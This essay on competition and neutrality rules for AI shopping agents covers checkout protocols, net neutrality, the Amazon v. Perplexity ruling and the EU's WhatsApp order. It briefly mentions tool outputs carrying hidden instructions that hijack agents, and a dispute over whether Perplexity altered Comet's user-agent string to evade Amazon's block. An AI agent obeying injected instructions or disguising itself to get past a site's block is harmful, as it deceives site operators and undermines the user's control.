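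Few purchases depend on any of this so far. Originality.ai, a company that checks online content, scanned more than 3 million websites in May 2026 and found 26 that had implemented UCP, or about one in 115,000. The 26 did not include the large retailers, so the count understates UCP's commercial use. Target and Walmart, for example, had switched on checkout in Gemini in January. The scan also took place before Google opened its Merchant Center tool for joining. Google has since extended checkout to Canadian shoppers (Osmundson, 2026, *Google Brings UCP Direct Checkout To AI Mode In Canada*).

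PYMNTS reports that about 61 million Americans start their shopping research with AI, but 59.7 percent of the most recent AI-assisted purchases ended on Amazon's own website. Walmart's checkout inside ChatGPT reportedly converted shoppers at a third of the rate of ordinary links to its site. Apple made money because iPhone customers gave up when they had to leave the app, whereas Walmart lost more customers when they had to stay in the chat. This is one retailer's early experience and could change as the checkout improves, but for now it gives shops a strong argument against paying a fee to stay inside the assistant.

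### Which app-store remedies would work for assistants

A limit on fees would be the easiest remedy to transfer from app stores to AI assistants. A court could let an assistant's owner recover only the cost of passing a customer to a shop, as the Ninth Circuit did for Apple. The owner could make up the lost fees by selling advertising or giving better placement to shops that use its checkout, so the rule would need to cover those practices too.

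The right to tell customers about a better offer is harder to transfer to AI assistants. An app developer controls its own screen and can put "$8 on our website" next to Apple's $10 button. A hotel in an AI assistant often has only a data entry, and the model selects which parts of it to repeat. An equivalent rule would require the assistant to pass on a seller's price and link unaltered whenever it recommends that seller. A good agent might make this rule less necessary, since it can look up the website's price itself if its owner lets it.

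The Ninth Circuit's equal-prominence rule works where a judge can compare fonts and buttons, but it doesn't fit an assistant that names only one hotel, because there is no second option to compare. The rule could still apply at checkout, where an assistant might show its own payment button beside a link to the shop. It could also cover confirmation prompts that appear before the assistant uses an outside service but never before it uses its own, since these work like Apple's warning screen.

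Donato's search test would work well on AI assistants for some requests. An auditor could send an assistant hundreds of versions of "find me another app store" or "book through Expedia" and count how often the right service appears. For "a quiet hotel in Lyon" there is no agreed list of right answers, so the test could detect a missing service but not a biased ranking.

UCP partly avoids the problem that Google's duty to share its catalogue was meant to address, because a merchant keeps its file on its own site, where any assistant can read it. Under ACP, the merchant gives its catalogue to OpenAI but can also send it to others. A rival assistant would still lack the record of which recommendations led to purchases, which neither protocol requires a storefront's owner to share.

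## Net neutrality and what it could mean for agents

An app store selects and displays apps, while an internet provider has the simpler job of carrying data between its customers and the websites and services they choose. Net neutrality is the rule that the provider must carry all of that data on equal terms. The law professor Tim Wu popularised the term in 2003, and officials and academics have since proposed extending the idea to search engines, phones and AI.

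### What the rule forbids

Data crosses the internet in packets, small pieces that each carry a destination address. Machines called routers read the address and pass the packet on. *Generative AI* (2026), a report by the French telecoms regulator Arcep, describes such a network as passive because routers do not alter the contents. The computers at either end interpret them.

Providers can also inspect packets and treat some worse than others. The American rules of 2015 banned them from blocking lawful content, from slowing traffic because of its content or the application that sent it (throttling), and from favouring some traffic in return for payment or to help an affiliated company (paid prioritisation). Customers could still buy a faster line, because that speeds up all their traffic.

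The bans on blocking and throttling had an exception for reasonable network management. A practice qualified if its purpose was mainly technical and the provider tailored it to that purpose, for example by slowing the heaviest users during congestion. Paid prioritisation had no such exception, because selling priority is a business decision.

### The incidents behind it

In 2005 Madison River, a small telephone company in North Carolina, blocked its internet customers from using Vonage, which competed with its phone service by selling cheap calls over the internet. It stopped and paid $15,000 after the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, investigated. In 2011 the Dutch phone company KPN announced that it would charge extra for using apps such as WhatsApp, which were replacing its text messages. The country's legislators responded with the first net neutrality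 law in Europe.

Comcast, the largest American cable company, was a harder case. In 2007 a customer noticed that Comcast was cutting off uploads through BitTorrent, a file-sharing program. Comcast sent each computer a forged message that the other had ended the connection. The company said it was managing congestion. The FCC found that it interfered even when the network was not congested, and with customers who were using little data, while leaving other heavy users alone. Comcast then adopted a system that briefly slowed the heaviest users at busy times, whatever software they were running.

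Opponents of the rule point out that such cases are few and that most ended once they became public. But Comcast had denied blocking BitTorrent, and few customers could have detected the forged messages.

### Investment and zero-rating

Supporters of net neutrality argue that a new website should not need an internet provider's permission, or a contract with every provider, to reach the public. Customers often have only one or two providers available, so they cannot easily switch if they are treated badly. Providers answer that heavy senders of traffic should help pay for networks, and that a ban on charging them reduces the return on building more network capacity. The companies that challenged the latest American rules predicted that their victory would "lead to more investment, innovation, and competition", according to NRTC's *Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals Strikes Down FCC's Title II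 Order*.

The evidence on how net neutrality rules affect investment is weak. The economist Hal Singer calculated that capital spending by the twelve largest American providers fell by 5.6 percent between 2014 and 2016, around the time of the 2015 rules. Free Press, a group that campaigned for the rules, found that spending by publicly traded providers was 5.3 percent higher in the two years after the vote than in the two years before. The two calculations cover different periods and companies, and Singer left out some of AT&T's spending, including spending on satellite television. Wolfgang Briglauer and colleagues compared 32 wealthy countries and estimated in 2022 that net neutrality rules reduced fibre investment by more than a fifth. This is the best evidence for the providers' case, but many of those countries came under the same EU regulation on the same day, which makes its effect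 hard to separate from other changes in Europe.

Zero-rating means exempting some services from a customer's data limit. It slows nothing down and gives the customer something free, so it is the most popular departure from neutrality. Supporters also argue that it brings poor people online, but in a 2016 survey of eight developing countries, the Alliance for Affordable Internet found that 88 percent of people on zero-rated plans had used the internet before getting one. India banned zero-rating that year.

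Zero-rating also gives a provider a reason to keep data limits low, since the exemption is worth little to someone with plenty of data. After the Netherlands prohibited it, KPN doubled the data allowance on some plans at no extra charge. This fits the theory, though it is only one company in one market. In the United States, AT&T exempted its own video service from customers' limits and offered other video companies the same exemption for a fee. AT&T's video service paid that fee to its own parent company, as Google's shopping unit did when it bid in Google's auction. An AI assistant could zero-rate a partner's booking tool by not counting calls to it towards a user's monthly limit.

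### American law since 2005

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2005 | The FCC adopts voluntary principles |
| 2010 | A court rules that the FCC could not enforce them against Comcast; the FCC writes binding rules |
| 2014 | A court strikes down most of those rules |
| 2015 | The FCC reclassifies broadband and adopts the three bans, which a court upholds in 2016 |
| 2018 | The repeal of the rules takes effect |
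| 2024 | The FCC restores them in April; the Sixth Circuit appeals court suspends them in August |
| January 2025 | The Sixth Circuit strikes them down |

Most of these reversals depended on one definition. American law distinguishes a telecommunications service, which transmits the user's information without changing it, from an information service, which offers a capability such as retrieving or storing information. Only a telecommunications service can be subject to the full duties of a public carrier. The FCC reclassified broadband as control of the White House changed, and courts generally accepted its reading because the Chevron doctrine required them to defer to agencies on ambiguous laws.

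The Supreme Court abolished Chevron deference in June 2024. The Sixth Circuit therefore interpreted the law itself in *Ohio Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2025) and held that broadband is an information service. The FCC will generally have no direct role in regulating home or mobile broadband unless Congress acts, according to Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025). The ruling also makes it harder to regulate AI agents' registries through the FCC. If a company that mainly transmits data offers an information service, a registry that answers searches almost certainly does too.

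Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality* noted that the decision left state laws in force. California's 2018 law contains the three bans and also forbids paid zero-rating and the zero-rating of only some services in a category. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit appeals court refused to halt the law, reasoning that the FCC could not give up its authority over broadband and still stop states from acting. The law led AT&T to end its paid zero-rating nationwide in 2021.

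Federal officials have since tried to weaken California's net neutrality law through funding. Trendacosta and Liu (2026) wrote in *California*, a campaign post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, that the terms of a federal broadband grant would make the state abandon the law, and urged the governor to refuse them. Law360 reports that California has told the federal government it will take the $1.8 billion but does not believe it has to stop enforcing the law. As of late 2026, the United States has no federal net neutrality rule, and there is a dispute over whether the grant's terms prevent California from enforcing the strongest state law.

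### The European regulation

The EU's Open Internet Regulation, which dates from 2015 and has applied since 2016, requires internet access providers to treat all traffic equally, regardless of sender, receiver or content. Providers may manage traffic by category if the categories rest on objective technical needs, and may take stronger temporary measures against congestion or security threats. They may also sell specialised services, separate from internet access, that need a guaranteed level of quality.

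The EU's Court of Justice has read the regulation strictly. In 2020 it ruled against a Telenor plan in Hungary that exempted six social and messaging apps from the data limit and slowed or blocked everything else once customers reached it. In 2021, in cases about Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom, it held that zero-rating chosen services for commercial reasons breaks the duty of equal treatment, even if nothing is slowed. The German regulator then ordered both companies to end such offers.

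The regulation still applies, and in July 2026 the European Commission published national regulators' ninth annual set of reports on it (*Annual country reports on Open Internet*, 2026). But in January 2026 the Commission proposed to fold it into a broader telecoms law, the Digital Networks Act. The proposal keeps the core duties, though epicenter.works, an Austrian digital rights group, objects that it drops 18 of the regulation's 19 recitals, introductory passages that guide interpretation and had strongly influenced the court's rulings (*Digital Networks Act*, 2026). The proposal would also let the Commission set detailed conditions for specialised services. BEREC, the body of European telecoms regulators, doubts that moving the rules into the new law simplifies anything and wants those conditions to complement its existing guidelines (*Net Neutrality in the DNA*, 2026).

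In Parliament, the lead negotiator, Michal Kobosko, has proposed a category of "significant traffic providers", companies that originate or deliver at least 2 percent of the EU's peak-hour downstream traffic. In *The Digital Networks Act's Wrong Turn*, written for the technology industry's Project DISCO, Loi (2026) calls the threshold arbitrary and expects the accompanying mandatory dispute resolution to force such companies to pay telecoms operators. An AI assistant that exchanges mostly text would probably stay below the threshold. epicenter.works' *Analysis of the IMCO Draft Opinion* (2026) warns that another committee's amendments would open loopholes for paid fast lanes. At the end of October the draft was approaching committee amendments, so the final wording is still open.

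### Carriage and selection

A router can deliver a packet without knowing what it contains, but an agent asked to "find a good plumber" has to judge plumbers. If 200 plumbers serve the area and 40 can come the same day, an agent that gave all 200 an equal chance would, four times out of five, choose one who couldn't come that day to fix a burst pipe.

The routing layer handles both carriage (resolving a name to an address, opening a connection and delivering a call) and selection (listing, ranking and choosing). A practical test is whether the user or agent has already named the destination. A user may ask an assistant to "find a quiet hotel in Lyon", which calls for selection, and a minute later to "book it through Expedia", which calls for carriage.

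| Rule for internet providers | Applied to carriage | Applied to selection |
|---|---|---|
| No blocking | Deliver every call to the service that the caller named | A registry has to leave most services off its shortlist |
| No slowing | Use the same queue, time limits and retries for every service | The nearest equivalent is a low rank, which some service must have |
| No paid priority | Sell no service a place ahead of others | The operator can refuse payment for rank but still has to rank |
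| Reasonable network management | Screen for malicious software, limit use during overload | Almost any judgement of relevance would qualify |

The duties fit carriage because there is a correct result to check against. A call either reaches the named service or does not, and it can be timed against a similar call to another service. If ChatGPT failed to use a connected travel app that the user had named, as it did at first for Skift, a no-blocking duty would require OpenAI to fix the problem, whether it came from a fault or a policy.

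Selecting among services means treating them unequally, so a ban on unequal treatment would forbid selection itself. James Grimmelmann raised the same objection to neutral search rankings. The ban on paid priority transfers best because it concerns the motive for a ranking and does not require a neutral order. But an operator could still favour its own services without any payment, so regulators would need a separate rule against self-preferencing.

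Gateways that carry agents' requests are also less passive than internet providers. Tools can return text with hidden instructions that hijack an agent, so a careful gateway reads what passes through it. A neutrality duty for gateways should therefore include a security exception broader than the one European law gives internet providers. An employer, as the gateway's customer, may also want it to admit only approved hotels, so the duty should bind the company that supplies the gateway and leave customers free to set their own limits.

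A more serious weakness of a duty on carriage is that it protects only requests that name a destination. An operator barred from slowing a competitor's tool can still list it fourth. As people delegate more of the choice of service to agents, the duty will cover fewer requests. The duty would still be valuable to a hotel whose regular guests ask for it by name.

### A gateway that delays a rival's tool

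Suppose a company runs a gateway and also sells a hotel-booking tool. Calls to its own tool take 40 milliseconds to pass through the gateway, and calls to a competitor's tool take 440. A person wouldn't notice the difference, but agents in Microsoft's simulated marketplace strongly favoured the first offer to arrive, and OpenRouter takes speed into account when it chooses a host. A delay at the gateway can therefore determine which tool an agent picks, even though the gateway's owner doesn't make that choice.

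The company explains that it scans tools it has not yet vetted and that the scan takes 400 milliseconds. These invented measurements show how to test the explanation.

| Tool | Gateway A | Gateway B |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's booking tool, vetted | 40 ms | 40 ms |
| Competitor's booking tool, not vetted | 440 ms | 440 ms |
| Unrelated calendar tool, not vetted | 440 ms | 40 ms |

An auditor who compared only the two booking tools would find no difference between the gateways. Testing the calendar tool as well would show that Gateway A delays anything unvetted, while Gateway B delays only the competitor. Comcast discriminated in the same way as Gateway B when it interrupted BitTorrent but left other heavy traffic alone.

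Gateway A passes this test, but its owner also decides how vetting works. If the owner vets its own tools in a day and makes competitors wait six months, the scan is a form of throttling. The exception for reasonable management should therefore require that any tool can be vetted on the same terms and in about the same time. The gateway must also record when each call arrives and leaves, because people outside the company need those times to fill in the table.

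### A fee for faster responses

Whether a fee for speed is acceptable depends first on who pays it. If a user or developer pays for quicker answers from every tool, this resembles paying for a faster broadband line, which net neutrality has always allowed. The fee is paid prioritisation if the owner of one tool pays the gateway to handle calls to that tool first.

The objection to paid prioritisation is clearest when capacity is short. Suppose a gateway can handle ten requests a second and receives nine on average, and the owners of tools that receive a third of those requests pay to have them handled first. A standard queueing model with random arrivals gives these average waits, in seconds.

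| Gateway's capacity | No fast lane | Paying tools | Other tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests a second | 0.90 | 0.13 | 1.29 |
| 12 requests a second | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.33 |

At either capacity, the fast lane only shifts waiting to tools that do not pay, without shortening the average wait. It also earns its owner less as the gateway improves, because the gap in waiting time between paying and other tools shrinks from 1.16 seconds to 0.25. The economists Jay Pil Choi and Byung-Cheol Kim made this argument about internet providers in 2010, saying that a company that sells priority may have less reason to expand capacity.

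Faster AI responses sometimes cost more to provide, though. Companies that run AI models process many requests together, and a quick answer may require a smaller batch and therefore more chip time per request. A fee that covers this cost pays for extra capacity, so other users need not wait longer. A workable rule would let operators sell speed to any caller at a published price, forbid them from selling priority to the services being called, and require them to show that the standard service did not slow down when the fast one began. Operators' own tools would have to use the same tiers, although a published price does little to restrain a company that pays it to itself.

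### Proposals for neutral AI

The fullest proposal so far concerns access to the models themselves. In *AI Neutrality*, published by a policy centre at Vanderbilt University, Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) propose banning companies that sell access to AI models from discriminating unreasonably among similar customers in price, access, speed or quality. The ban would cover favouring a company's own applications or those it has invested in. Companies could still offer priced tiers of service, but would have to publish their prices and their policies on priority and refusals.

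The main example is Windsurf, which sold a coding tool and relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude. In 2025, after reports that OpenAI would buy the company, Anthropic gave Windsurf less than five days' notice that it would lose direct access to several Claude models. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and a spokesperson cited the need to reserve capacity for lasting partnerships. Anthropic also sold a competing tool, Claude Code. Some Windsurf users left, and the sale to OpenAI never closed.

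A customer who has picked a model is asking for carriage, so the proposal avoids the problem of judging answers. But it would not stop a model from favouring its maker's hotel partner. Its draft statute is also broader than its argument, because it has no size threshold and would bind a start-up with one small model as well as Anthropic. The ban depends on customers being "similarly situated", and Anthropic could reply that a customer about to join its main competitor is not.

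Sceptics think competition between models makes such a rule unnecessary. Market figures cited by Ramzanali and Rajan give this view some support. OpenAI's share of business spending on models fell from half in 2023 to 27 percent in 2025, while Anthropic's reached 40 percent. Windsurf also offered models from several companies. Ramzanali and Rajan answer that a series of temporary leaders can each do lasting damage to the firms that depend on them. Their argument is plausible where customers want one particular model, as many of Windsurf's did, but weaker where customers can easily switch to another.

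Arcep wants to go further and apply the open internet to every intermediary that people use to reach online services, including AI agents. It argues that platforms play a routing role like that of internet providers because they "structure, filter or prioritise" access. But net neutrality forbids providers to filter and prioritise, and an agent cannot work without doing both. Arcep's recommendations are more cautious than the comparison. They include open protocols between agents and services, fair conditions for access and more transparent models, but no duty to treat all content alike.

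Other proposals focus on the user's right to bring an agent. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) calls for agents that users control, supported by open standards and market regulation. A draft bill from US senator Mark Warner would require large platforms to admit agents that act for their users, according to his office's summary (2026). One analysis of the bill objected that nobody yet knows how to prove that an agent stayed loyal to its user (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents*). This objection concerns how agents choose, since an agent admitted to every platform could still choose badly for its user.

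Arcep also points to a French rule that governs part of how an intermediary selects what it offers. Digital newsstands, the apps that sell access to many newspapers, must accept political and general news publishers who ask to join, on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. This duty can work because the law defines who qualifies and the newsstand still decides what to put at the top. A registry for agents could similarly have to list any service that proves its identity and passes a security check. A service that the registry refused could then appeal against a stated reason.

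## Amazon and WhatsApp: platforms that shut out rival agents

A neutrality duty on the companies that carry an agent's request would not bind the site that receives it. Amazon has tried to keep other companies' shopping agents out of its online store, first through the courts and then with technical blocks. Meta shut other companies' AI assistants out of WhatsApp. Both Amazon and Meta refused access to Perplexity, an AI search company.

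### How Comet shops on Amazon

Perplexity released a web browser called Comet in 2025. It runs on the user's own computer and works much like Google's Chrome, except that the user can switch on an AI agent, the Assistant, to carry out tasks. These facts come from the Ninth Circuit's 2026 opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*.

Suppose a user who is logged in to Amazon asks the Assistant to buy a travel adapter. The browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it, as any browser would. The Assistant sends a screenshot to Perplexity's servers, which work out the next step and send back an instruction, such as to open a particular product. The browser carries it out, Amazon returns a new page, and the cycle repeats. Amazon's servers exchange data only with the user's computer, but the screenshots sent to Perplexity can include private details of the user's account.

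Browsers identify themselves to every site with a short line of text called a user-agent string, and Comet's did not reveal that an agent was in use. If it had, Amazon could have blocked the Assistant. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon first detected and blocked the agent.

Amazon reportedly asked Perplexity to stop using agents in its store about a year before the dispute became public. Perplexity agreed, then started again when it released Comet, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025). Amazon sent a formal demand to stop, which Perplexity called "bullying", and sued in November 2025.

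### The two sides' arguments

Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, and a similar California law. Under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 of loss in a year. Amazon counted the many hours its employees had spent building tools to block Comet as a loss.

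Authorisation was a harder question because the account holders had given their permission. Amazon relied on a 2016 Ninth Circuit ruling against Power Ventures, a company that let people see their contacts from several social networks on one page. Power's users had agreed to let it promote itself to their Facebook friends. Facebook told Power to stop, and the court held Power liable for carrying on. The judges compared Facebook to a bank, where someone borrowing jewellery from a friend's safe deposit box needs the friend's permission to open the box and the bank's permission to enter the building.

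Amazon cited security researchers who had found risks in Comet. It also warned that the Assistant might not choose the best price, product or delivery method, which would make shopping on Amazon worse. It claimed a right to decide which outside agents could use its store. In a blog post quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon To Perplexity Agents*, Amazon wrote that applications that buy for customers should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions".

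Perplexity replied that the Assistant is ordinary software with no intentions of its own. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and payment details at checkout. On this view, Amazon has already given the customer access and has no say over which tools the customer uses. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity also accused Amazon of trying to suppress a competing AI product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling.

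The accusation is plausible. Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising in 2025, around a tenth of its revenue, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). An agent that goes straight to a travel adapter gives Amazon fewer chances to sell anything else. But Amazon may also have a real security problem. The shopping experiments partly support its worry about bad purchases, but agents did much better in neutral shops, so Amazon could reduce this risk by changing its own pages.

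### The injunction and its reversal

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order meant to last while the case continues. She had indicated that the decision was close. She found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering password-protected accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's.

The injunction barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's protected systems (Cooley, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*, 2026). It also required Perplexity to delete the Amazon data it had collected (The Decoder, *Amazon gets court order blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). But the Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

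On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. The court was the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

The court first considered who had accessed Amazon's computers, and did not decide whether Perplexity needed Amazon's permission. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court read "whoever" as covering people and companies but not a tool such as the Assistant. The Supreme Court has defined access as entering a computer system. The court found that the user had entered Amazon's servers with the Assistant's help. Perplexity received screenshots and may have sent instructions, but the court held that these activities alone did not amount to entry.

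The court added that the CFAA is mainly a criminal law, so judges must resolve real ambiguity against liability. Under Amazon's reading, a customer who switched on the Assistant might be guilty of helping Perplexity commit a crime, and the judges doubted that Congress intended this.

They also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Perplexity argued that Amazon's expert had been unable to fully reproduce the security risks. Only one of the risks in the expert's statement involved a shopping website, which was not Amazon. The court concluded that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

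Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case returned to the trial court, where Amazon can still try to build a stronger record.

### Whose visit is it?

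The Ninth Circuit's answer depends heavily on how Comet works. The table compares Comet with two earlier cases against companies that used Facebook data, and with Meta's agent, Muse.

| Service | Computer that contacts the site | Who directs the activity | Outcome under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrandTotal's browser extension, which logged data Facebook sent to users | The user's | The user, by browsing normally | A trial court found no liability in 2022 |
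| Comet on Amazon | The user's | Perplexity's servers, at the user's request | The user accesses Amazon, on the present evidence |
| Power Ventures on Facebook | Power's, as the 2016 ruling implied | Power, with users' consent | Power liable |
| Muse on Amazon | Apparently Meta's | Meta's model, at the user's request | No ruling |

Comet falls between Facebook's cases against BrandTotal and Power. Comet's Assistant moves around the site, whereas BrandTotal's extension only recorded what the user was already seeing. Power's 2016 defeat is a weaker precedent than it looked, because the judges assumed that Power had accessed Facebook and focused on whether it had permission.

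The result could be different for Muse, which Meta says runs on a virtual machine (a simulated computer) in Meta's cloud. If so, Meta's machines would contact Amazon directly, which Perplexity's did not. The Ninth Circuit expressly left open whether a company could control an agent in such a way that the company itself enters a site.

This distinction has little to do with what the user wants. Someone who asks Comet for a travel adapter gives the same instruction and permission as someone who asks Muse for one, yet only the request to Comet clearly falls under the ruling. The distinction also gives developers a reason to run agents through the user's own computer, where a shop will find it harder to tell an agent from a person.

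Treating every visit as the user's own would be simpler, but it could protect companies that build tools for abuse. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, gives an example in comments added to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). In 2007 Ticketmaster won a case against RMG, whose software, as Goldman understands the facts, let ticket brokers grab scarce concert tickets. RMG also relayed the brokers' requests through its own network addresses to make them less likely to be blocked. If the court had treated the brokers as the only visitors, Ticketmaster might have had to pursue each of them separately. Goldman expects courts to look more closely at what each software company does for its users, which he expects to lead to inconsistent rulings and high legal costs.

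### What Amazon can still do

The judges wrote that they were not creating a legal regime for AI agents, and that Perplexity might still be liable on other grounds, such as tort law. In a footnote, they added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service with users.

Amazon could therefore use contract law against customers who break its terms by using an agent, for example by closing their accounts, though few shops want to punish people for buying from them. Goldman warns that if many websites wrote such terms, people would risk breaking them by accident in everyday life. But he also sees the case for letting the law support a site owner that has stated its wishes as clearly as Amazon has, since owners need to be able to exclude visitors to fend off attacks.

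The ruling does not oblige Amazon to serve agents, and Amazon blocked Meta's Muse without a court's help. Bishop (2026) reported the block in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* on 20 September, ten days after the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the Perplexity case. Amazon had first asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, and Meta declined. Amazon now shows a pop-up saying that the agent is not authorised when Muse tries to shop there.

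Amazon objects that Muse captures customers' login details and does not disclose that it is an agent or which company runs it. Meta says that the AI model never sees a password, because a separate secure system stores it. Both statements can be true, since Meta can hold a password that its model cannot read. A customer's safety then depends on how well Meta protects that system, which Amazon cannot inspect.

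Muse is one of Amazon's many targets. By November 2025 Amazon had blocked the tool that ChatGPT uses to fetch live information from websites, along with crawlers from Google, Meta and Perplexity. In Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025), Scot Wingo, whose company helps retailers adapt to AI agents, says Amazon does not want to be "the back end of the internet".

Amazon also uses its own agent on other companies' websites. Buy for Me, which it began testing in its app in April 2025, lets customers order products that Amazon does not sell, and the agent completes the checkout on the seller's website with the customer's details. In early 2026 some small retailers complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking, and Amazon replied that they could opt out. Sellers can opt out only after they discover the listing, whereas Amazon expects other companies to keep their agents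 out of its store unless it agrees.

Shopify, by contrast, let Muse in. Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, attributes the split largely to advertising. Retailers like Amazon want to keep shoppers' attention so they can sell ads and suggest additional purchases. Shopify earns its money from the merchants that use its software and payment service, so a sale through Muse is worth about as much to it as any other. Its choice is therefore weak evidence that Amazon's security concerns are unfounded.

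### Meta closes WhatsApp to other assistants

A business can connect its own systems to WhatsApp through the WhatsApp Business API. An airline, for example, might use it to answer questions about a booking. AI companies used it to let people message their assistants on WhatsApp, including ChatGPT and smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke.

On 15 October 2025 Meta changed its terms to bar companies from the WhatsApp interface if their main service was an AI assistant. According to SCL's *European Commission opens antitrust investigation into Meta’s new policy* (2025), businesses could still use AI for support functions such as automated customer service. An airline could therefore keep its chatbot on WhatsApp, but OpenAI could not keep ChatGPT there, while Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, remained available. The ban applied to new assistants immediately and to existing ones from 15 January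 2026, according to Verdict.

Italy's competition authority acted first. It was already investigating how Meta had built Meta AI into WhatsApp, and in November 2025 it extended the case to the new terms, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*. In December it ordered interim measures, which protect the market while the investigation continues. According to PPC Land's *EU pushes Meta toward interim measures over WhatsApp AI lockout*, the measures covered Italy's 37 million WhatsApp users, and the authority named Microsoft's Copilot, ChatGPT, Perplexity and Luzia among the affected assistants.

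The European Commission opened its own investigation on 4 December 2025. It initially left Italy out, but later took over the Italian case, according to European Interest's *European Commission keeps measures over Meta’s antitrust breach*. In February 2026 it told Meta that it might order interim measures. Meta readmitted rival assistants on 4 March, for a fee. The Commission also objected to the fee, and in May Meta offered one month of free access, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*.

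On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore the terms that had applied before 15 October 2025, including free access, within five working days. The order lasts until the investigation ends, or June 2029 at the latest. If Meta disobeys, it risks a fine of up to 10 percent of its annual turnover, plus daily penalties.

### The Commission's reasoning and Meta's defence

To impose interim measures, the European Commission must show that the conduct appears illegal at first sight and that waiting would risk serious and irreparable harm. It argues both points in *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). It found that WhatsApp had apparently dominated messaging in the European Economic Area since at least January 2023, and that Meta had then closed an interface it had developed for others and previously opened to them. In the Commission's view,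 the fee had the same practical effect as the ban.

The case was urgent because the market for AI assistants was moving quickly. Teresa Ribera, who is in charge of EU competition policy, argued in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that the market could tip towards a few large companies before an ordinary investigation finished. She added that half of the companies that had complained were American.

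Meta called the order "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). It objects that OpenAI and other very large companies now get a paid business product for free. The complaint has some merit because the restored terms include free service messages, which are the replies a business sends to people who write to it. An assistant sends little else, so it could use the system heavily and pay almost nothing, while a shop that sends promotions has to pay.

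But Meta had set those terms itself, and a fee per message affects an assistant very differently from a shop. At a hypothetical price of 5 cents per reply, a user who received 20 replies a day would cost the assistant's owner €30 a month, more than many people pay for a subscription to an AI assistant. A shop that answered one question a month from each customer would pay only 5 cents per customer. Ribera called the actual fee "not economically sustainable for competitors" but did not say how high it was, so outsiders cannot easily check her claim. Apple's 27 percent commission on linked purchases had a similar effect.

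Meta also argued that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified the ban and that paid access was real access. The Commission rejected all three arguments in its full decision, which it published in October, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

The main case may depend on whether rivals need WhatsApp. In *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*, the law firm Steptoe expects that the Commission will have to prove that the interface is indispensable to competing assistants, not just an attractive way to reach users. That would be difficult to prove for ChatGPT, which has its own app and hundreds of millions of users, and easier for a small assistant that people know mainly from their chat list.

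The Commission may not have to meet this test. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Google's refusal to make an Italian car-charging app work with Android Auto, its software for car dashboards. The court held that a dominant company that has developed a platform for other companies to use can break the law by shutting one of them out, even if that company could survive without the platform. The Commission has described WhatsApp's interface as developed for third parties, which fits this easier test. The test could make companies more reluctant to open their interfaces.

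Steptoe also points to an awkward precedent, the interim measures that the Commission imposed in 2001 on IMS Health, a company that sold data on medicine sales. A court suspended them within months because it seriously doubted the legal reasoning. Before the WhatsApp case, the Commission had used interim measures under its current powers only once, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. Meta said it would appeal.

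### A shop and a channel

Amazon is a store that turned away an outside agent, while WhatsApp is a channel whose owner, Meta, excluded rivals to its own assistant. Meta was on opposite sides of the two disputes, since it wanted its agent to use Amazon's store.

| | Comet on Amazon | Muse on Amazon | AI assistants on WhatsApp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Anti-hacking law | Technical block | Competition law |
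| First result | Injunction after four months, paused before it took effect | Block soon after Muse launched | Italian order about two months after Meta announced the ban, EU order after eight |
| Position after the latest ruling or block | Injunction cancelled, main case continues | Amazon keeps Muse out | Meta must give free access during the investigation |

The comparison is slightly too favourable to Amazon, which launched its own AI agents in 2025 and so competes with the agents it shuts out, as Meta does on WhatsApp. Perplexity raised this in its defence, but the Ninth Circuit decided the appeal on other grounds.

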